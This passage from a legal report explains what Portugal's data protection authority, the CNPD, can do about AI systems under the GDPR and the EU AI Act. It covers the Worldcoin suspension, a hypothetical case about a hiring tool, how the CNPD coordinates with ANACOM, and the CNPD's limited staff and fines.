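If Portugal designated the CNPD for the uses in Article 74(8), some of these requests would go to the CNPD instead. For example, the Inspectorate-General of Internal Administration, which oversees the police, would ask the CNPD for documents about an AI system used by the police. The CNPD could obtain such documents from the supplier under its own powers, even if it was still not on the Article 77 list. For documents about a hiring system, the CNPD would still have to ask ANACOM.

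## What can the CNPD do about AI systems under data protection law?

The CNPD can investigate most uses of personal data in AI systems in Portugal, order changes, suspend or ban the use of the data, and impose fines. These powers come from the GDPR and two Portuguese laws of 2019, so they do not depend on the Article 77 list. But they apply only to organisations that handle personal data, often the deployer of an AI system rather than its provider. The CNPD also has few staff and imposed only two fines in 2025.

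### Where the CNPD's authority comes from

The GDPR applies directly in Portugal. According to the law firm Linklaters, Law 58/2019 adapts Portuguese law to it, and Law 59/2019 implements Directive 2016/680 on police and criminal justice data. These rules cover any AI system that processes information about an identifiable person, whether or not the AI Act classifies the system as high-risk.

The AI Act does not affect the GDPR or the directive, except through two articles that permit additional uses of personal data, according to the current Article 2(7) in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. A company that ranks job applicants with AI therefore already has duties under the GDPR, even though most of its AI Act duties have not begun.

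The GDPR does not cover national security, and data protection authorities cannot supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity. The CNPD would therefore have little power under the GDPR over an AI system that helps a judge decide a case.

The CNPD has also refused to apply parts of Law 58/2019 that it considers contrary to EU law. One of them denies people access to their data when the organisation holding it has a duty of secrecy. If an employer relied on this exemption to avoid telling applicants how it had assessed them, the CNPD would probably disagree.

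### The powers in Article 58 of the GDPR

The GDPR distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Under Article 58, the CNPD can:

- order either of them to provide any information it needs for its tasks
- carry out audits and enter premises, with access to the equipment used, subject to procedural law
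- order either of them to bring its use of data into line with the GDPR
- restrict the use of data temporarily or permanently, or ban it
- impose fines, which for the most serious infringements can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher

A ban on using personal data can amount to a ban on using the AI system. A tool that ranks job applicants, for example, cannot work without their data.

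The CNPD used its power to suspend data processing against Worldcoin, a project that offered people cryptocurrency in exchange for iris scans. Decision 2024/137, published on 26 March 2024 according to DataGuidance, stopped Worldcoin from collecting biometric data for 90 days. Biometric Update's *Portugal orders Worldcoin to stop collecting iris biometrics for 90 days* reports that the CNPD cited complaints that Worldcoin had scanned minors without authorisation and informed people poorly. International Business Times' *Portugal Orders Sam Altman-Backed Worldcoin To Stop Collecting Biometric Data* reports that more than 300,000 people in Portugal had already provided their data. The CNPD acted before it had finished its investigation, and it could suspend an AI system's use of personal data in the same way.

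The CNPD has less freedom when a company has its main EU establishment in another member state, because that country's data protection authority leads on cross-border cases. According to PPC Land's *Portugal's data watchdog issued just 2 fines in all of 2025* (2026), the CNPD was the lead authority in 16 cases in 2025 and took part in 18 others. In urgent cases, it can still act alone within Portugal, but only for up to three months.

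### What the AI Act adds

Some provisions of the AI Act give tasks to the national data protection authority. In Portugal that is the CNPD, so the government does not need to designate it for those tasks.

Article 5 of the AI Act bans the police from using real-time remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in public spaces. It allows exceptions for a few purposes, such as finding missing persons or preventing a terrorist attack, but only in countries whose own law permits them. If Portugal permits such use, the police must notify both the CNPD and the market surveillance authority each time, and both authorities must report to the Commission every year. The task of approving the use in advance could go to the CNPD, a court or another independent authority.

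Article 26(10) covers identification after the event, for instance from recorded video. From December 2027, the police must document each use in the case file, show the CNPD that record on request and send it annual reports. They can withhold sensitive operational data, but the CNPD keeps its separate powers under Directive 2016/680. It can therefore get these records from the police without an Article 77 request.

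The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any high-risk use of personal data, including extensive profiling that significantly affects people. An organisation that cannot reduce the risk enough must consult the CNPD before it starts. Article 26(9) of the AI Act requires deployers to use the information the provider gives them when they write this assessment.

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights more broadly. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority. Since July 2026, the deployer has been able to refer to its data protection impact assessment or copy parts of it. ANACOM may therefore receive analysis that the CNPD is better qualified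 to judge, but Article 27 does not require ANACOM to forward it.

Article 57 concerns regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI systems under an authority's supervision. As adopted in 2024, it requires the authorities running a sandbox to involve the data protection authority if a system uses personal data. A participant does not face data protection fines if the CNPD actively supervises the project and gives guidance on compliance, and the participant follows the sandbox plan and acts on the guidance in good faith. The CNPD would therefore have to be careful about what it approves.

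Article 4a, which the Digital Omnibus added, allows organisations to use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in AI. The 2024 text gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The permission now also covers deployers of those systems, as well as providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Organisations must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also record why they needed the sensitive data, not share it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Article 4a doesn't name data protection authorities, but the CNPD can demand those records under the GDPR and check whether the reasons are valid.

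### A hypothetical example: ranking job applicants in Lisbon

Suppose that in 2028 a private company in Lisbon starts using a new AI tool from a Portuguese provider to rank job applicants. A rejected applicant complains to the CNPD that the tool appears to mark down people who have taken long sick leave. Because the tool profiles people, the provider cannot claim that it is not high-risk.

The CNPD could start with the employer, which is the controller of the applicants' data. It could order the employer to explain its legal basis for using the data and to hand over the rankings, its impact assessment, its contract with the provider and the provider's instructions for use. Article 13 of the AI Act requires these instructions to state the tool's accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. The instructions might support the applicant's suspicion,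 but the CNPD would probably need the underlying test results to confirm it.

| Material | Who has it | How the CNPD could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants' data and rankings | Employer | GDPR order to the employer |
| Data protection impact assessment | Employer | GDPR order to the employer |
| Instructions for use | Employer and provider | GDPR order to the employer |
| Logs under the employer's control | Employer | GDPR order to the employer |
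| Technical documentation and detailed test results | Provider | Through ANACOM, or directly if the provider is a processor |
| Logs under the provider's control | Provider | Through ANACOM, or directly if the provider is a processor |

The CNPD may need ANACOM's help, depending on how the hiring tool works. If the tool runs on the provider's servers and the provider handles applicants' data for the employer, the provider is a processor, and the CNPD can order it to supply the information needed for the investigation. That arguably includes test results in the provider's AI Act file. If the provider only sells software that runs on the employer's computers, it may not process applicants' data. The CNPD would then have to ask ANACOM for the file under Article 77, and ANACOM might object that the CNPD is not on the list of Article 77 authorities. The CNPD would also need ANACOM to organise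 any technical test under that article.

The remedies differ too. The CNPD could fine the employer and order it to inform applicants properly, change how it uses the tool or stop using it on their data. It could also examine whether the employer had broken the GDPR's restrictions on solely automated decisions. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a ranking that largely determines who gets an interview.

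ANACOM could order the provider to correct the tool or withdraw it from the market, which would protect applicants at every company that uses it. It could fine the provider only if Portugal adopted rules on penalties. The labour authority, ACT, could investigate discrimination under employment law. The applicant would have to go to court for compensation.

### What the CNPD cannot reach

The first gap concerns providers that process no personal data in Portugal. The CNPD could stop the Lisbon employer from using the tool, but it could not order the software company to redesign the tool. The CNPD would have to take action against other employers one by one, or persuade ANACOM to act.

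An AI model can contain personal data from its training, which narrows this gap slightly. In an opinion requested by the Irish data protection authority, the EDPB (2025) concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that authorities must assess anonymity case by case. If a model is not anonymous, the GDPR can apply to the model as well as to the data a customer enters into it. But the CNPD would still need jurisdiction over the company, and another country's authority might have to lead the case.

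The second gap is harm that doesn't involve personal data. If an employer used AI to write a job advertisement that discouraged older people from applying, the employer might not process any applicant's data. The labour authority would be the natural body to handle this.

### What happens if the CNPD and ANACOM disagree?

ANACOM and the CNPD can reach different conclusions without contradicting each other. ANACOM might find that the ranking tool complies with the AI Act, while the CNPD finds that the employer told applicants nothing about it.

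ANACOM and the CNPD could come into conflict if both have to judge the same use of data. For example, the provider might have used health data to check its tool for bias. ANACOM would examine whether this met the conditions of Article 4a, and the CNPD would examine whether it complied with the GDPR, which still applies.

The best guidance comes from the Court of Justice's 2023 judgment in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21). Germany's competition authority had prohibited Meta from combining Facebook users' data with data from other services and websites without their consent, partly because it considered this contrary to the GDPR. The Court held that a competition authority can examine compliance with the GDPR if it needs to do so to establish an abuse of market power. But the EU treaties' duty of sincere cooperation limits how it may do this:

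- If the data protection authority or the Court has already ruled on the same or similar conduct, the competition authority cannot depart from that ruling on the GDPR. It can still draw its own conclusions under competition law.
- If it has doubts about such a ruling, or the data protection authority is investigating the same conduct, it must consult that authority and may have to wait for its decision.
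- The data protection authority must answer within a reasonable time. If it does not, the competition authority can continue its own investigation.

The duty of sincere cooperation binds all national authorities, so the same approach should apply to ANACOM, even though the judgment did not concern the AI Act. If the CNPD had already decided that the provider's use of health data broke the GDPR, ANACOM could not treat that use as lawful under the GDPR. The judgment does not address the reverse case, in which the CNPD would have to interpret the AI Act, but the same duty suggests that the CNPD should consult ANACOM first.

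This duty also gives the CNPD an argument if ANACOM refuses to share a provider's file only because the CNPD is not on the Article 77 list. But it gives the CNPD no new powers over providers, so it closes neither gap. It also helps only if the CNPD has the resources to respond in time.

### The CNPD's resources and recent work on AI

The CNPD had 29 employees in July 2024, most of them aged 50 or over, according to its activity plan for 2025, *Plano Anual de Atividades para o ano de 2025* (2024). The draft budget provided for seven more. By the end of 2025 the CNPD had 36, its highest number so far, according to PPC Land, which cites the authority's annual activity report. The CNPD still considered this too few. It recruited 19 people that year, but 11 left.

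The CNPD's initial budget for 2025 was about €3.7 million, mostly from parliament, and it spent about €2.6 million. This underspending suggests that finding and keeping staff was at least as difficult as getting money. In its plan, the CNPD had already called for a law that would let it offer recruits more competitive terms.

The CNPD doubled its inspections to 244 in 2025 and opened 88 proceedings that could have led to fines. It imposed only two fines, totalling €47,000, one on a local government body and the other on a company that had sent unsolicited marketing. The CNPD blamed a shortage of specialists, paper-based procedures and weaknesses in the law. In September 2025 it sent parliament a draft law to move these proceedings online and clarify which court hears challenges to its fines. Until such a law passes, an order to stop using data is probably a greater risk to an AI deployer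 in Portugal than a fine.

The CNPD's work on AI has mostly been building expertise and cooperating with other authorities. In its 2025 plan, it aimed to strengthen its capacity to deal with AI, but said that the effectiveness of this work depended partly on new legislation. In 2025 it began coordinating a working group on generative AI in the Ibero-American data protection network and took part in an ANACOM conference on AI and data protection. It is also a member of the European Data Protection Board, which in January 2026 joined the European Data Protection Supervisor in supporting a simpler AI Act but calling for stronger safeguards for fundamental rights.

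The CNPD has since published a plan for 2027 to 2029 that includes hiring and training AI specialists, according to ECO's *Reforçadas inspeções a tratamento de dados pessoais de saúde, justiça e segurança* (2026). It will prioritise inspections in health, justice, internal security and digital public services, some of the areas where AI could affect people most. It also plans contact points with the police, the courts and bodies that share responsibilities with the CNPD. ANACOM is an obvious candidate because it already shares supervision of the Digital Services Act with the CNPD. A contact point there could help the two coordinate investigations of AI systems before the main high-risk rules apply.
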